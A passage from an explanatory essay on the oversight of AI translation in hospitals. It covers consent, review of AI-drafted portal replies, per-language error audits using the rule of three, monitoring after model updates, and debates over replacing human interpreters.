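An error in consent to surgery may deprive the patient of a choice that nobody can restore after the operation. The consent conversation can wait if the surgery can. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, an emergency paediatrician said that translated consent forms must be available instantly because an hour is too long. Hospitals can meet that demand for common procedures by keeping approved forms on file. A community paediatrician in the same study said that less common languages often lack even the most common materials. An interpreter would have to read the form aloud in those languages.

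Kokorelias and colleagues recommend a stop rule that requires the clinician to defer to an interpreter whenever the patient's understanding is uncertain. When the clinician is using an app, a nod should not be enough to show that the patient understands. If surgery cannot wait and nobody can interpret, staff can use the app to tell the patient what is happening, but they should not record the exchange as informed consent. They should note that no interpreter took part and hold a proper conversation as soon as they find an interpreter.

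Agent-drafted portal replies need review by both a clinician and a translator, because the advice and the translation can each be wrong. The clinician has to go first, since any later edit to the English would make the checked translation out of date. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. The drafts did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A translator's check will further reduce any time saved, so the case for using an agent here is weaker than the speed of drafting suggests.

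Leaving non-urgent messages to AI alone, as in the scheme Haynes sketches, is hard because someone has to understand a message before they can tell whether it is urgent. It would be safer to let software handle replies chosen from an approved list, such as opening hours, and send anything about symptoms or medicines to people. If the hospital can't find an interpreter for a message that may be urgent, a clinician should treat it as urgent and try to reach the patient however they can.

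### Monitoring each language after launch

A test before launch covers one version of the software and one set of texts. Clinicians later write about new treatments, and new patients speak other dialects. Martos and colleagues call for an oversight body to monitor quality after launch, because a model can perform worse when the texts it translates come to differ from those it was trained on.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that translators score a sample of translations periodically, for example every month, while automatic scores cover routine monitoring. They would use software to measure how similar the source texts are, then choose a varied sample. This is a good way to find unusual failures, but a hospital also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate reliably.

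Results need to be reported separately for each language. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, the Google app's overall error rate was 33.3%, but the rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese combined and 42.9% for the other four languages. A hospital whose patients mostly speak Spanish could see a low average error rate even while its Burmese speakers received dangerous translations.

An audit can find no errors even when the translation system makes some. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random translations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. To be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is no higher than about 1%, a hospital needs about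 300 random translations without one. If auditors find one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

| Translations in one language | Time to collect 300, auditing every one |
|---|---|
| 200 a week | 1.5 weeks |
| 20 a week | 15 weeks |
| 2 a week | Nearly 3 years |
| 6 a year | 50 years |

For some languages, a hospital will never collect enough evidence to justify less review, and results from other languages can't fill the gap. If auditors find no errors in 290 Spanish translations and ten Somali ones, the Somali error rate could still be as high as 26%. The practical course for rare languages is to keep reviewing every text.

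Hospitals could also pool their audits if they used the same model, instructions and kinds of text. Fifty hospitals that each had two Somali translations a week would collect 300 in three weeks. Lopez and colleagues propose a shared collection of clinical texts and verified translations, with patients' identities removed. That would help hospitals test a model, but each would still have to check how it performed on its own clinicians' writing.

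*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If auditors catch only 60% of serious errors, and find none in 300 translations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, not 1%. Hospitals can measure the share auditors catch by adding known errors to the audit sample. They should audit both the machine's drafts and the reviewed versions to see how many errors the reviewers are catching.

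Earlier test results are less relevant to a new version of the model. Lopez and colleagues recommend repeating the tests on old documents after a model change or a major change in workflow, and running another small live pilot after a significant model update. A change to the model's instructions warrants the same checks.

For these tests, a hospital could keep a fixed set of difficult texts in each language, including phrases such as "hold the warfarin" and doses typed without punctuation. A translator would compare the old and new versions' translations of these texts. A set of 50 could expose a bad update, but finding no errors would not show that the update is safe, because the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Reviewers should therefore check more translations for a while after each update. If a vendor updates its model every three months, a hospital would need to audit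 about 23 translations a week in each language to collect 300 before the next update.

### A lower standard of care, or none at all

Lopez Vera, of the California University of Science and Medicine, argues that routine use of AI in place of qualified interpreters would "normalize a lower standard of care" for patients with a language barrier, and that AI should remain an optional supplement supervised by trained clinicians and professional interpreters. Kokorelias and colleagues also want AI to supplement interpreters rather than replace them.

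Others worry more about the patients who get no help. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong suggests that machine translation could help close this gap, which is worst when patients need written instructions quickly. Lopez and colleagues would keep translators in charge of the final text, but they also want federal rules to specify when hospitals can use machine translation without human review.

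The evidence strongly supports the concern about accuracy. Machine interpreting did much worse than trained interpreters in several languages, and its wrong translations sound as confident as its correct ones. It is less certain that AI will lead hospitals to cut interpreting, because none of the studies measured this, but there is a clear incentive to do so. Imperial College London, which is exploring AI tools for Arabic, Polish and Portuguese speakers leaving hospital, lists lower demand for interpreters among the possible benefits. It puts the cost of interpreting to the NHS at £110 million a year.

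Clinicians who don't know a patient's language can't judge the translation, which weakens the proposal for clinicians to supervise AI. Supervision by people who know the language is much stronger, and it doesn't have to be slow. Asian Health Services in Oakland, where multilingual staff review every machine translation, told Haynes that this approach had greatly reduced the time it takes to translate documents. It does not use AI for interpreting.

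The claim that many patients now get no professional interpreting is also well supported. Research led by Ricky Odedra at Imperial College London found that professional interpreters took no part in discharges from a paediatric emergency department, even when there was a language barrier. Staff and families relied on gestures, relatives or machine translation instead, so these families were discharged without the professional standard that Lopez Vera wants to protect.

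There is much less evidence that unreviewed AI translation is better than nothing. Kokorelias and colleagues write that any language assistance improves comprehension, adherence and satisfaction compared with ad hoc efforts, citing Martos and colleagues. But Martos and colleagues had translators rate texts and did not measure what patients understood or did. Lopez Vera explicitly does not address whether AI can be better than no interpreting. A benefit is likely in Spanish and doubtful in Somali, but nobody has shown one in a trial.

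Refusing to provide AI translation doesn't stop patients from using it. According to *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Spanish-speaking caregivers already used translation software on portal text or asked their children and other relatives to translate it. All 20 caregivers in the study wanted the portal in their own language. A hospital that provides a tested tool can at least choose the software, protect patients' information and offer a number to call about anything unclear, protections that a parent using a free app at home doesn't have.

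The evidence therefore favours a strict rule against using AI to replace an available interpreter, and a more flexible rule where patients would otherwise get no language help. If a hospital cuts its interpreting budget after buying an app, interpreters will be available less often and staff will use the app as a last resort more often. A hospital can guard against this by defining when an interpreter counts as unavailable, including which services staff must try and how long they should wait before using AI alone. It should also track interpreter hours per patient in each language. If those hours fall after the launch while the number of patients stays the same, the app is probably replacing interpreters.

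Starting with the languages that the software handles well, as Lopez and colleagues advise, can also widen the gap between patients who speak different languages. If a hospital stops there, Spanish speakers will get their instructions sooner while Somali speakers wait as long as before. Briva-Iglesias warns that multilingual care could become "more efficient and more unequal at the same time." The hospital could avoid this by using the money and staff time it saves on Spanish to speed up human translation into Somali.

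### Reliability, safety culture and trustworthiness

Briva-Iglesias approaches oversight through Human-Centered AI Language Technology, a framework developed with Sharon O'Brien that has three pillars. *Reliability* means a system suits its purpose and performs consistently across languages, tasks and conditions. *Safety culture* covers how an organisation prepares for failure, including training, monitoring, incident reports, clear roles and rules for escalation. *Trustworthiness* means people have good reason to trust a system because they can inspect, challenge and correct what it does.

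The framework builds on earlier work about AI in general. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) connects reliability with technical practices such as audit trails, which it compares to aircraft flight recorders. It connects safety with management and trust with independent oversight. Briva-Iglesias applies these ideas to language, where a system can be reliable for one patient but not the next.

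Its most useful addition to the harm formula is an explanation of why reviewers catch or miss errors. The formula treats the share they catch as a fixed number, but a translator who has four minutes for each sheet and no clinician to ask about a missing dose will catch fewer errors than the same translator with more time and support. Managers control those conditions, so an error that reaches a patient may result from poor staffing as well as from faulty software or a reviewer's inattention.

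The framework also distinguishes how much people trust a tool from how much they should trust it. The two differed when physicians trusted quality labels more than back-translation. Briva-Iglesias recommends interfaces that highlight uncertainty about medicines, doses, negatives and times, and that make errors easy to correct and report. The aim is to put people where they are "genuinely positioned to detect and correct consequential failure."

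Briva-Iglesias also calls for explicit thresholds below which digital tools should not displace professional services, but does not specify them. Without numbers, almost any hospital could claim to have a safety culture. The framework also comes with no trial showing that hospitals following it make fewer errors.

Hospitals could measure each pillar. For reliability, they could publish the error rate in each language with its upper limit. For safety culture, they could report what share of planted errors reviewers catch and how long staff take to act on an incident report. Trustworthiness is harder to measure, but an outside reviewer could pick ten translations that patients or interpreters had disputed and check whether the hospital recorded what went wrong, who approved the text and whether the patient received a correction.
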